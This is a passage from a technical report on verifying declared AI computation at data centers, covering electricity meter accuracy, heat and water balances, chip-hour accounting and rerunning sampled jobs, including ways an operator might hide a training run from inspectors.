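If engineers calculate losses as the gap between two sets of meters, the result also includes any calibration error in either set. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) compares energy readings from inside the servers of the Sierra supercomputer with readings from wall meters that each covered 360 servers. It puts network switches at 15 watts per server and "power supply and other losses" at 15%. Ardestani and colleagues allow only 4% for power supplies in Meta's racks. The machines differ, so both figures may be right, but calibration error could also explain some of the difference.

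Enough backup batteries to run the whole example site for ten minutes hold about 15 megawatt-hours, less than 0.01% of the quarter's electricity. But a large battery that takes in 400 megawatt-hours every night and returns 340 every day would lose 60 megawatt-hours a day. That adds up to 5,400 over the quarter, almost 3% of the site's electricity, so the balance needs a meter on that battery.

### Readings at the racks

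Operators archive the readings that their equipment already provides and rarely install billing-grade meters on thousands of racks. The cheapest of these readings come from the racks' own power supplies. In Meta's power supplies, a metering chip samples voltage and current, a processor averages the power over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value every few seconds.

Ardestani and colleagues tested these readings in two ways. They connected an oscilloscope to the input of a single rack, and they compared the summed readings of the power supplies under a panel with the panel's own sensor, using panels that fed only computing racks and their cooling units. The power supplies read consistently high in both tests. The researchers plot the gap but don't state its size in the text. They suggest that it comes partly from the averaging method and partly from caution by the manufacturer,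 since a low reading could lead an operator to overload a circuit.

Meta's engineers corrected for this by taking the 70th percentile of the power-supply readings in each minute, which matched the panel sensors best. They wanted to avoid tripping breakers, so they tuned the correction to peaks in power. A verifier wants total energy, so it would have to repeat the comparison with averages.

The Green500, which ranks supercomputers by operations per joule, uses the three levels of power measurement defined in TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*. Level 1 allows meters with 5% accuracy and lets the operator measure a fraction of the machine and scale up. Level 2 requires 2% accuracy and measurement of at least an eighth of the computing servers, with some alternatives for large or small systems. Level 3 requires measurement of every participating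 part of the machine, with revenue-grade meters or others accurate to 1%. The 1% can be either a hard limit or one standard deviation, so two "1%" meters may differ in quality.

In *Green 500*, Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026) measured the power of one cluster at the Swiss university EPFL at two of these levels. They ran the ranking's benchmark, which solves a very large system of linear equations, on 80 servers with four Nvidia H100 chips each. For Level 2, they read the distribution units in the racks once a second and got an average of 274.4 kilowatts. The following year, for Level 3, they metered the electrical rails above the racks and got 291.9 kilowatts, 6% more.

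Only part of that gap is measurement error. The rails also supplied cooling fans and the network of a neighboring group of servers. The second run was also 3% faster, after the vendor replaced defective thermal pads on some chips, and the energy for the whole calculation rose by only 3.5%, from 31.2 to 32.3 kilowatt-hours. Richart and colleagues name coarser sampling and noise in the monitoring software as further causes, but don't say how much each cause contributed. A verifier with these two records and no notes on what had changed could easily have attributed the whole 6% to meter error or falsification.

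Their results also contain what is almost certainly a misprint, which a balance can catch. With each chip limited to 350 watts, they list an energy of 35.6 kilowatt-hours, but their other figures give 25.6. The benchmark takes about two-thirds of N³ operations, where N is the number of equations, here 1,943,040, so the run takes 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the listed speed of 8.85 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, it lasts 553 seconds, and at the listed 167.0 kilowatts it uses 25.6 kilowatt-hours.

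Servers can be fitted with better sensors. In *DiG*, Libri, Bartolini and Benini (2018) put a low-cost sensor behind the power supply of each of the 45 servers in a working cluster, and reported a standard deviation below 1%. But an inspector who arrives months later has to rely on whatever sensors the operator had installed at the time.

### Counters on the chips

Most AI chips also report their own power use. Recent research typically treats these readings as the true values. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), for example, checks two devices against wall power and then uses the chips' own readings throughout, because external meters are hard to deploy across large clusters.

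The accuracy of power readings for recent Nvidia GPUs is not settled. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) cites errors within ±5% and contrasts this with Nvidia's claim of ±5 watts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the ±5% figure to Nvidia. For a chip drawing 700 watts, 5 watts is 0.7% and 5% is 35 watts. It is safer to assume ±5%, since both papers cite independent measurements that support it.

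*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) cites a finding that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool samples power during only about 25% of the running time on recent chips, and so under-reports energy. Nvidia's software also offers a cumulative energy counter. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter instead of the power readings because one-second averages blur short bursts of work. A verifier can subtract one archived counter reading from a later one to get the energy used between them, even if the operator saved nothing in the meantime.

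Comparisons with outside meters are mostly small. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), researchers plugged a workstation into a smart plug and collected 13,571 paired readings over 49 runs. For ordinary workloads, they found

wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU reading + 76 watts

They take the slope of 0.97 as confirmation that the counter is accurate, but a slope below 1 is a little odd. The workstation's power supply wastes some energy, so each extra watt at the GPU should draw more than one watt from the wall. Either the counter read high, the plug read low, or other parts of the computer used less power when the GPU worked harder. A consumer smart plug is not a good enough reference to tell which.

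The fixed 76 watts points to a larger limitation, which is that GPU counters don't measure the power used by the rest of the server. In *Coca4ai*, Gay, Bilinski and Ligozat (2024) compared processor and GPU counters with external wattmeters on a 12-server research cluster. For completed jobs, the counters recorded 76 kilowatt-hours and the wattmeters recorded 229. Multiplying the counter readings by a constant brought them within 16% of the wattmeter readings on average, but the right constant was about 3.0 for completed jobs and 4.7 for jobs that ran out of time. Power is easier to estimate for large AI servers because GPUs use a larger share of it, typically more than 70% in Meta's racks.

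Agreement between two readings proves little if they have a common source. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) found that two controllers in a server gave matching values for the server's total power. Because both values might have come from the same sensors, the match could not be used to judge accuracy, and the researchers had to compare readings from neighboring points in the power supply instead.

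### Why a year of readings keeps the same error

As in nuclear accounting, a year of readings averages away a meter's random scatter but leaves its calibration error at full size. Adding more meters has the same limit. Suppose each meter's calibration error has one part of its own, with standard uncertainty σ₁, and one part that it shares with every other meter of its type, with standard uncertainty σ₂. If n meters measure equal loads, the uncertainty of their total is

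σ = √(σ₁²/n + σ₂²)

The example facility would need about 2,430 racks like Meta's, with 36 chips each. If the individual error σ₁ is 3% and the shared error σ₂ is 1%, the individual errors shrink to 0.06% of the total, but the shared error stays at 1%, or about 6,100 megawatt-hours of IT energy over a year.

Shared errors are common because manufacturers use the same sensor design, firmware and calibration equipment for a whole product line. Meta's power supplies are an example, if they read high because of deliberate caution in the design. The TOP500 rules let nine meters with 3% accuracy count as a 1% measurement, since 3% divided by √9 is 1%, but state that this assumes uncorrelated errors, which may not hold for nine meters from one production run. At EPFL, Richart and colleagues used three different models of meter on their four rails because those were available locally, but the variety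 also makes a shared error less likely.

The practical remedy is to test some of the meters against a more accurate instrument of a different make and correct the archived readings for any error found. That instrument's uncertainty then carries over to the corrected total. This works for past readings only if the meters and their software have not changed since those readings were taken.

### How far the balance closes

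The table below applies these figures to the example quarter. It uses the strictest UK limit for the grid meter, the Level 3 and Level 2 accuracies for panels and distribution units, and ±5% for GPU counters. It assumes 3% for power supplies. In the example, GPUs account for 70% of IT energy, and the verifier estimates the other 30% to within 10%. All meters at one level share the same error, so having many meters doesn't reduce the percentage error.

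The last column compares each level with the grid meter, after adding the rest of the site's consumption. This comparison includes the uncertainties of the grid meter (550 megawatt-hours), cooling (540), conversion losses (1,600) and other uses (260). At panel level, the conversion estimate contributes slightly more uncertainty than the panel meters do. Moving the IT meters to the input side of the uninterruptible power supplies would remove that estimate and cut the unexplained amount from 2,300 to 1,800 megawatt-hours, but the verifier would know less about how much electricity reached the racks.

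An unexplained 2,300 megawatt-hours is about what 1,350 of the site's 87,500 chips would use if they ran all quarter on an unmetered circuit. Chips on metered circuits leave no gap in this balance, whatever they compute, because the balance does not depend on energy per operation.

| Level | σ of the reading | σ over the quarter | Unexplained at one σ, and share of site electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
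| Grid connection, against a second meter with its own transformers | 0.3% | 550 MWh | 770 MWh (0.4%) |
| Panels that feed the racks | 1% | 1,500 MWh | 2,300 MWh (1.2%) |
| Distribution units in the racks | 2% | 3,000 MWh | 3,500 MWh (1.9%) |
| Rack power supplies, uncorrected | 3% (assumed) | 4,500 MWh | 4,900 MWh (2.6%) |
| GPU counters plus an estimate for other IT equipment | 3.6% | 5,500 MWh | 5,800 MWh (3.0%) |

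## How closely do heat and water match the electricity?

Electricity meters in a data center all work in much the same way, so they can share an error. A verifier can check them by measuring the same energy as heat, with different instruments. A fault that makes a current transformer read low has no effect on a thermometer in a water pipe.

Engineers calculate the heat that a liquid carries away with

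Q̇ = V̇ × ρ × c × ΔT

Q̇ is the heat per second, V̇ is the volume of liquid flowing past per second, ρ is the liquid's density, and c is its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. ΔT is the temperature rise between the supply pipe and the return pipe, measured in kelvin (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius. The imagined facility rejects an average of 87.5 megawatts of heat over its quarter. If its cooling water warms by 10 K, the pumps have to move about 2.1 cubic meters of water per second.

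A heat meter consists of a flow meter, a pair of thermometers and a calculator that adds up the product of flow and temperature difference over time. Stauffer, Saba and colleagues (2021), in *Smart sensors network for accurate indirect heat accounting in apartment buildings*, rate such meters as the most accurate way to account for heat. European law regulates them because people pay heating bills based on their readings.

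### Errors in the heat meter

When quantities multiply, the squares of their percentage errors add:

(σ_Q/Q)² = (σ_V/V)² + (σ_ρ/ρ)² + (σ_c/c)² + (σ_ΔT/ΔT)²

Suppose the flow meter has a standard uncertainty of 1%, and the 10 K temperature rise has one of 0.05 K, or 0.5%. If the properties of the liquid are known exactly, the standard uncertainty of the heat is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1%. Over the example quarter that is 2,100 megawatt-hours, almost four times the uncertainty of the grid meter. Both errors come mainly from calibration, so a longer record doesn't shrink them.

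Such a plant would be well equipped. The European limits for a mid-grade billing meter designed for temperature rises of 3 K and up allow an error of about 4.2% at full flow and a 10 K rise. Flow measurement accounts for 2%, the thermometers for 1.4% and the calculator for 0.8%. If the true error is equally likely to lie anywhere within that limit, σ is 2.4%.

Small temperature rises are the main difficulty in measuring the heat. *iDataCool* (Meyer, Ries and colleagues, 2013) describes a cluster at the University of Regensburg cooled with hot water. Its main thermometers were accurate to 0.2 K, but the water warmed by only about 5 K. If the errors of the two thermometers are independent and within that limit, they alone give the heat measurement an uncertainty of 3.3%. The ultrasonic flow meter on the rack circuit was accurate to 1%, while the simpler meters on the other circuits were accurate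 to only about 10%.

The operator's pump settings matter for the same reason. Jadhav and Liu (*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, 2026) studied a year of records from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In 2023 its pumps moved about 200 kilograms of coolant per second in winter and 350–400 in summer. At a heat load of 9 megawatts, the higher flow cuts the temperature rise of water from about 11 K to about 6 K, so the same thermometer error causes nearly twice the percentage error in the calculated heat.

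The values used for density and specific heat can introduce error into the formula, as Frontier's published records show. Jadhav and Liu found that the dataset's heat column had been calculated from flow and temperature rather than measured separately, using a single specific heat of 3,709 joules per kilogram per kelvin in all 49,869 records. They preferred 3,500, a standard value for a half-and-half mixture of water and glycol (antifreeze), which differs from the dataset's value by 6%.

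That disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. The flow meters recorded gallons, and the dataset's kilogram figures are based on the density of pure water. The glycol mixture is about 5.5% denser, which almost cancels the difference in specific heat.

A bigger doubt is whether this loop contains glycol at all. Jadhav and Liu describe the coolant as pure water in one place and use the properties of glycol in another. *Thermo-Fluid Modeling Framework for Supercomputer Digital Twins*, by Kumar, Greenwood and colleagues, treats Frontier's coolant as water with a small dose of additives. If that is right for this loop, the published heat figures are about 11% too low. A verifier could settle the question by testing a sample of the coolant, and could then recalculate the heat if the operator had kept the raw flows and temperatures.

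### Heat that misses the meter

Even a perfect meter on the liquid loop misses the heat that escapes into the room. Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, represent this in a building simulator with

Q_liquid = (1 − f) × P

Q_room = f × P + L

P is the power of the IT equipment, f is the fraction of its heat that leaks into the air, and L is the heat from the uninterruptible power supplies in the same room. The example uses a leak of 5% and power supplies that pass on 94% of their input. The liquid then receives heat equal to 0.94 × 0.95, or 89%, of the electricity that entered the power supplies. A verifier who compared only that heat with that electricity would find an 11% shortfall even if the site's records were accurate.

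Air handlers remove the rest of the heat, usually by passing it to chilled water, which the operator can also meter. Suppose 10% of the example site's heat leaves through the air handlers, and the verifier knows that amount to within 10%. The resulting uncertainty is 1,900 megawatt-hours, as much as that from the liquid loops, which carry the other 90%. The combined σ is about 2,700 megawatt-hours, or 1.4% of the site's heat.

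In an air-cooled hall, all the servers' heat goes into the room air. This can make the balance easier, because a single meter on the air handlers' chilled water captures almost all the heat released in the room. But some buildings blow outside air through the racks and straight out again. Engineers would then have to measure the flow and temperature of air across large openings, where both vary from one spot to the next. An error of 10% would not be surprising, and few operators would have reason to record these measurements.

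The match also depends on where the heat is metered. A chiller works like a refrigerator, and its compressor's electricity ends up as heat in the water on the warm side, so a meter on the cold side doesn't measure it. Cooling tower fans warm the outdoor air directly, so their energy never passes through a water meter. In Jadhav and Liu's model of Frontier, tower fans account for 1,325 of the 1,814 megawatt-hours that the pumps and fans used in a year. A verifier therefore has to subtract the outdoor equipment's electricity from the total before comparing it with the heat.

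Heat stored in the cooling water causes a mismatch with the electricity records only over short periods. If the example site's pipes and tanks hold 2,000 cubic meters of water, warming it by 5 K stores about 12 megawatt-hours, which is eight minutes of the site's heat and less than 0.01% of the quarter's. Grant, Bortot and colleagues report in *Providing Thermal Stability for an Exascale Supercomputer* that Frontier's main cooling loops respond over minutes, while the chips respond to changes in load within seconds. Heat records therefore smooth out any fast pattern in the electricity.

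### Balances at working machines

In published measurements, heat and electricity match much less closely than the instruments should allow. The closest match comes from Frontier. Kumar and colleagues calculated the power of its 25 cooling units from the heat in the cooling water, to use as an input to a simulation. The results closely matched power sensor readings that arrived later, although the paper gives no percentage and the test covered only about 15 hours.

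*A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) reports that, in telemetry from the same machine, the heat removed was 94.5% of the power consumed. But *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) reports an average IT load of about 12 megawatts for 2023 and average waste heat of around 9, only 75% of the load. If the loop contains water and the dataset's constant is wrong, the corrected heat is about 10 megawatts, which still leaves almost 2 megawatts unaccounted for.

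Two features of Frontier's pipework could cause errors of this size. According to Kumar and colleagues, about a tenth of the flow sometimes goes to cool a file storage system. When flows are low, another 10–15% bypasses the racks and mixes with the hot return. The bypass causes no error if the flow meter and thermometer both sit after the mixing point. If only the thermometer sits before that point, the calculated heat is 11–18% too high. Neither effect obviously explains a shortfall, and the two averages may cover different equipment. The gap shows why a balance based on published averages also needs a pipe diagram.

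*From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) reports that cooling water carried away only about 90% of the electrical power measured for a cluster built on Intel's Knights Landing processors. The share should have been closer to 100%, because liquid cooled everything in the cluster, including the power supplies and network switches, and the insulated racks had no fans. The share didn't fall when the water was warmer, which the paper takes as a sign that the insulation worked. But if so little heat escaped, heat loss probably doesn't explain the missing 10%. A calibration error seems more likely, or a power meter that covered some equipment outside the water loop.

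At Regensburg, the share of heat that reached the water fell steeply as the water got hotter, because warm racks lose more heat to a cool room. Meyer and colleagues estimated that better insulation could almost double the usable heat at 70°C, which implies that only a little over half of the electricity was reaching the water as heat. They had retrofitted an existing machine, and its power supplies and switches were still air-cooled.

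The gap between the heat measured in the water and the electricity used at a real site may be 5–25%, even if the instruments are accurate to 1 or 2%. A stable gap is still useful. If a verifier establishes that the water normally carries away heat equal to 90% of the electricity, a three-month period at 99% needs an explanation. However, an operator who knows when the verifier is measuring can influence what counts as normal, a weakness that nuclear inspectors also found in their baselines.

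### How nuclear power plants do better

The operator of a nuclear power plant has to measure its heat output far more precisely, because the plant's license limits the reactor's thermal power. The operator measures the flow of feedwater, the water going in to be boiled, and multiplies it by the energy each kilogram gains as it is heated into steam. American safety analyses traditionally had to allow for a 2% error in this figure, but since 2000 regulators have accepted a smaller allowance from operators who can justify it. Operators who measure the flow by timing ultrasound pulses through the feedwater commonly reduce the error to 0.3–0.4% at 95% confidence, or a σ of about 0.2%. Many then raised their plants' output by up to 1.7%, and the extra electricity easily pays for the meters.

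Thermometer errors also matter less in a reactor than in a data center. Each kilogram of reactor feedwater gains about 1,800 kilojoules, mostly from boiling, while a kilogram of data center water that warms by 10 K gains 42. An error of 0.5 K therefore changes the reactor figure by about 0.1% and the data center figure by 5%. Because each kilogram of feedwater absorbs so much heat, a 3,000-megawatt reactor needs about 1,700 kilograms per second, less than the imagined data center needs to remove 87.5 megawatts.

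Even these meters can have an undetected bias. In 2003, the operator of the Byron plant in Illinois discovered that noise had distorted its ultrasonic flow readings and that its reactors had been running slightly above their licensed power.

Nuclear plants also cross-check their instruments systematically. The German engineering guideline VDI 2048 sets out a standard method. Engineers write down every balance that must hold, then adjust all the readings until the balances close exactly, while keeping

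Σ ((adjusted value − reading) / σ)²

as small as possible. Good instruments therefore move little and poor ones move a lot. If an adjustment is more than 1.96 times its own standard uncertainty, the engineers suspect that reading.

Suppose the example site's electricity record gives 189,000 megawatt-hours with a σ of 550, and its heat records, with an allowance for outdoor fans, give 186,000 with a σ of 2,700. The method lowers the electricity figure by about 120 megawatt-hours and raises the heat figure by about 2,880. The reconciled total has a σ of 540, so the heat records barely improve the precision of the electricity figure, but they can be used to test it. The gap of 3,000 is 1.1 times its standard uncertainty, which is unremarkable. A gap of more than about 5,400 would call for an investigation.

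A nuclear power station has many overlapping meters on its feedwater, steam and condensate, so the pattern of adjustments needed to reconcile their readings often shows which meter is faulty. A verifier with only two totals can't tell which is wrong when there is a large gap between them. Data centers could copy the nuclear method by reconciling every cooling unit and panel separately. Frontier's 25 cooling units would allow this.

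### From heat to water

The latent heat of warm water is about 2.43 megajoules per kilogram. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so a tower that removes one kilowatt-hour of heat purely by evaporation uses 3.6/2.43, or about 1.5, liters of water.

The water meter shows a larger number, because the tower also loses liquid water:

make-up = evaporation + blowdown + drift

Make-up is the fresh water the operator adds, and blowdown is the water the operator deliberately drains. Drift is the fine spray the fans carry away, though modern towers catch nearly all of it. If drift is 0.002% of the circulating water, the example site loses about 0.3 million liters a quarter out of 180 million.

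Blowdown limits the minerals that vapor leaves behind. Operators describe their buildup by cycles of concentration, C, the mineral content of the tower water divided by that of the make-up. In a steady state, the minerals that enter with the make-up must equal those that leave with the blowdown and drift, so C = make-up / (blowdown + drift). Combining this with the water balance gives

make-up = evaporation × C / (C − 1)

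| Cycles of concentration | Make-up per kWh removed by evaporation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 liters |
| 3 | 2.3 liters |
| 4 | 2.0 liters |
| 6 | 1.8 liters |
| 10 | 1.7 liters |

At four cycles, about 135 million of the imagined facility's 180 million liters evaporate and 45 million are drained. The evaporation removes 91,000 megawatt-hours, or 48% of the site's heat. At ten cycles, the same meter reading would imply that 162 million liters evaporated and removed 58% of the heat. A verifier can avoid this ambiguity if the operator metered the blowdown. With a 2% error on the make-up and 5% on the blowdown, the verifier would know the evaporated volume to about 3%.

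### Weather and the evaporated share

When evaporation removes only half of the heat, the other half warms the air that passes through the tower. The split depends mostly on the weather.

The same computers using the same electricity can need nearly twice as much water on a hot, dry afternoon as on a winter day. On the winter day, a cooling tower might draw in air at 0°C and 80% relative humidity and blow it out saturated at 20°C. Evaporation then removes about 58% of the heat, and the tower evaporates 0.86 liters per kilowatt-hour. On the hot afternoon, air might enter at 35°C and 40% humidity and leave saturated at 32°C. The tower then evaporates 1.6 liters per kilowatt-hour, more than the computers' heat alone would require, because the evaporation also cools the incoming air.

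At four cycles, the imagined facility's 48% would be a little low even for winter. That makes sense if the operator ran part of the plant dry on cold days, but the same figure would look suspicious after a hot summer.

Weather stations keep hourly temperature and humidity records that no data center operator controls, so a verifier can calculate the expected share for the whole quarter. The verifier can also check the tower's water temperature. Evaporation cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in damp cloth in moving air. Jadhav and Liu assume that Frontier's towers cool water to within 4 K of this limit, and the machine's supply water followed the seasons, from about 12°C in winter to 29°C in summer. At a site without chillers, logged water temperatures below the wet-bulb temperature would be physically impossible.

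The balance is still imprecise. If the weather calculation gives the evaporated share to within 8% and the meters give the evaporated volume to within 3%, the heat inferred from water has a σ of about 8.6%. That is some 16,000 megawatt-hours in the example, six times the uncertainty of the heat meters. Operators can also change the fan speeds, the water temperature and the number of towers running dry, which shifts the share, so 8% would be too low an estimate without the control logs.

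### Sites that leave no water record

Many of the largest AI data centers remove heat without evaporating water. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies air-cooled chillers at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. These systems circulate liquid in closed pipes and release its heat through metal fins, so after the first fill the operator only replaces what leaks. Metered water use is therefore nearly the same whether the chips are busy or idle.

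Hotter coolant makes this design more practical, because a dry cooler works only if the liquid is warmer than the outside air. Ko and colleagues simulate a system supplied with water at 45°C and find that its cooling consumes no water on site. Some plants spray water on their dry coolers only during hot spells, so their water record covers a few weeks of the year at most.

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano uses lake water for cooling and does not evaporate it in a tower. *Environmental sustainability in basic research* (2023) reports that the centre pumps 420 liters per second from the depths of Lake Lugano and returns the water warmer. At that rate, it would pump more than 3 billion liters in a quarter. The heat removed can't be calculated from the volume alone, but it can be if thermometers on both pipes measure how much the water warms.

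Misidentifying the cooling system can make an estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI mistook Fairwater's condensers for evaporative towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Its estimates from outside a site are more accurate when the cooling type is known. It estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from the seven towers at a Google building in Omaha, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit implies. Elsewhere, its estimates of IT power fell between 77% and 118% of reference values. A verifier can use this method without the operator's help to set a rough upper limit on the heat a site could have rejected, but not to determine how much it did reject, because equipment can sit idle.

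### An independent check on energy alone

Heat records strengthen the electricity record only if they come from separate instruments. An operator that lacks heat meters might estimate heat from power, as the simulation in *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* does when it multiplies power by 0.945. A verifier who mistook such estimates for measurements would find excellent agreement even if the power record were false. Raw flow and temperature readings are much better evidence. Where cooling towers evaporate water from a public supply, the water company's bills also provide an outside record, though they are less precise than heat meters.

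Even if all three records agreed, they would show very little about the computation. A kilowatt-hour warms the coolant by the same amount whether the chip used it for training, answering customers or waiting for data. Readings from separate cooling units can show which racks were busy, but not what work they were doing.

Cooling can even change how much computation a given amount of energy supports. At Regensburg, processors running the same test program drew about 7% more power when the water leaving the racks was 70°C instead of 49°C. The extra electricity became heat, so the heat and electricity would have matched equally well at either temperature.

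## How is declared computation counted and checked?

Proposals for what an operator would declare about its computation are broadly similar. For each job, the operator would report which chips it used, when the job started and ended, the number format, the number of operations and the kind of work.

The number format matters because it changes how fast a chip can run. Kimpson and colleagues list published peak rates for Nvidia's A100 chip that range from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If a record omits the format, the maximum work in a declared hour on that chip is uncertain by a factor of 32.

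These entries are enough to calculate totals, but they don't show that a job ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a fuller registry that holds everything needed to repeat a training run. It includes the training data, the settings, the random seed (a number that fixes the run's random choices) and checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved during the run). To protect the operator's secrets, the registry might stay encrypted except inside a data center that both sides trust.

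### Two ways to total a job

One way to count a job's operations is to start from the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Two run the model forward, and four work out how to adjust it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as the hidden run at the imagined facility. Answering a request needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. With the same model, the facility's 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of customer service would process about 180 trillion tokens in the quarter, a total that a verifier could compare with the operator's invoices.

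The other way is to calculate computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, peak rate, utilization and running time, as introduced earlier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies could use this calculation to audit their customers. If nobody measured utilization, the company can apply a default value to the chip-hours it billed.

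The two totals can differ even if the operator is honest, because chips often do the same calculation twice. Training reuses intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recompute them later. The operations that the job strictly needs are called model FLOP, and all the operations the chips perform are called hardware FLOP. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Repeating the whole forward pass once would add only a third, so a verifier could reasonably ask whether some of the extra 50% came from another job.

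### The chip-hour balance

A verifier who has counted the chips knows how many chip-hours were available, and the operator has to say where they went:

chips × hours = declared use + idle time + downtime + unexplained

The imagined facility has 87,500 chips, which gives 189 million chip-hours over 90 days. Suppose the chips were idle for 6% of that time and out of service for 4%. If utilization averaged 40% over the whole quarter, it averaged about 44% while the chips were working, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per working chip-hour.

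| Millions of chip-hours | Everything declared | Training run left out |
|---|---|---|
| Declared use | 170.1 | 113.4 |
| Idle time | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Downtime | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 56.7 |
| Total | 189.0 | 189.0 |

An operator that wants to hide the 56.7 million chip-hours could report them as idle time or downtime. Power records could expose this, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew 63 to 96 watts when idle and can draw about 400 watts when busy.

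A more convincing lie would be that the customer service ran at lower utilization. The service needs 113.4 million chip-hours at 44% utilization but about 170 million at 30%, so claiming 30% would leave no chip-hours unexplained. The chip count and the list of jobs could both be accurate, and the totals would still match despite the false utilization figure.

### Compute accounting with sensors outside the chips

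Baker and colleagues define compute accounting as verifying how much computation an operator's AI chips did and that declared uses account for a high fraction of it. Previously, the term meant only estimating how much computation a customer used. They warn that no simple measurement gives a chip's rate of computation, because utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%. They describe three approaches that rely on sensors outside the chips, all of which also need some way to confirm that the declared jobs are real.

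| Approach | What the verifier estimates from sensors | What counts as explained |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Chip-hours in use | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilization) |
| Convert power to operations | Hardware operations performed | Declared model operations × an allowance for recomputation |
| Match physical signatures | Chip-hours in use | Chip-hours whose measurements fit a confirmed job |

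The verifier can address the lie about slow customer service by crediting the operator only with the chip-hours that an efficient operator would have needed. If the verifier sets the best achievable utilization at 50%, the declared customer service accounts for 101 million chip-hours, however slowly the operator says it ran, and 69 million remain unexplained.

The same rule would leave 19 million chip-hours unexplained even if the operator honestly declared everything, because the facility's real utilization was 44%. But if the verifier assumes too low a utilization, a skilled operator can exploit the difference. If the verifier assumes 50% and the operator secretly reaches 60%, the operator could declare enough work to explain all 170 million working chip-hours, finish it early and have 28 million chip-hours left over, enough for a hidden run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

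Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the achievable figure from similar jobs on similar hardware, and helping inefficient operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. The verifier also needs to check the chip's peak rate if the manufacturer might be helping the operator. It could compare the chips with known ones, or take some apart and scan them.

Converting power to operations avoids any assumption about how well the operator uses its chips. The verifier estimates

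operations = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

where P is the chips' power and η is the number of operations they perform per joule. Since η is the inverse of energy per operation, it is just as hard to pin down. Even the time of day can affect performance. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1–2% over the day while it trained its Llama 3 model.

Often a verifier could use power data only to narrow a server's work to a few possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chips were training and another if they were serving customers. An operator can exploit this ambiguity. Suppose one server could have done either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually runs 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It can then show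 results for everything it declared and keep an equal amount of work hidden. Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring operators to assign each job to the servers that suit it.

Another difficulty is deciding how much recomputation to allow. The strictest rule, allowing none, has little effect on serving customers, which normally involves no recomputation, but it would make training substantially less efficient. It also conflicts with the assumption that work is done efficiently, so a verifier can't apply the strictest version of both to the same training run.

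To match physical signatures, the verifier needs to know how power draw or data traffic varies over time during a confirmed job. The verifier then counts only the chip-hours that show the expected pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. An operator might defeat it by running a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the pattern the same, though Baker and colleagues leave open whether that is practical.

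A verifier may not need to explain every chip-hour, because some chips can be ruled out, as Scher and Thiergart point out. If inspectors confirm that a group of 128 chips has only a slow connection to the outside, those chips can serve text requests but can't contribute efficiently to a large training run. This holds regardless of how much recomputation the chips did or how efficient they were. New methods of training over slow connections could weaken this argument.

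The operator must then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. At the hypothetical facility's rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.3 million chip-hours, or 3.3% of the quarter's total, so an uncertainty of several percentage points in utilization is too large to rule out such a run.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Re-execution tests whether declared jobs are real. For a training run, the verifier picks a checkpoint at random, repeats the training on trusted hardware up to the next checkpoint, and compares the resulting parameters with the ones the operator saved. For jobs that serve customers, the verifier reruns a random selection of requests.

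The rerun has to give the same answer, which is hard because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what the operator must record for an exact rerun: the chip model, the exact parameters, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model serves customers.

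The working paper also proposes using those last digits to check how fully the chips were occupied. Larger batches generally use chips more efficiently, so an operator that wants its service to customers to look slow could claim to have used small ones. But batch size can affect the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. If the operator actually used large batches, a rerun with the small ones it declared may not reproduce the saved results exactly.

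Sampling works in much the same way as it does for cans of plutonium. If a fraction p of the declared work is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false item is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

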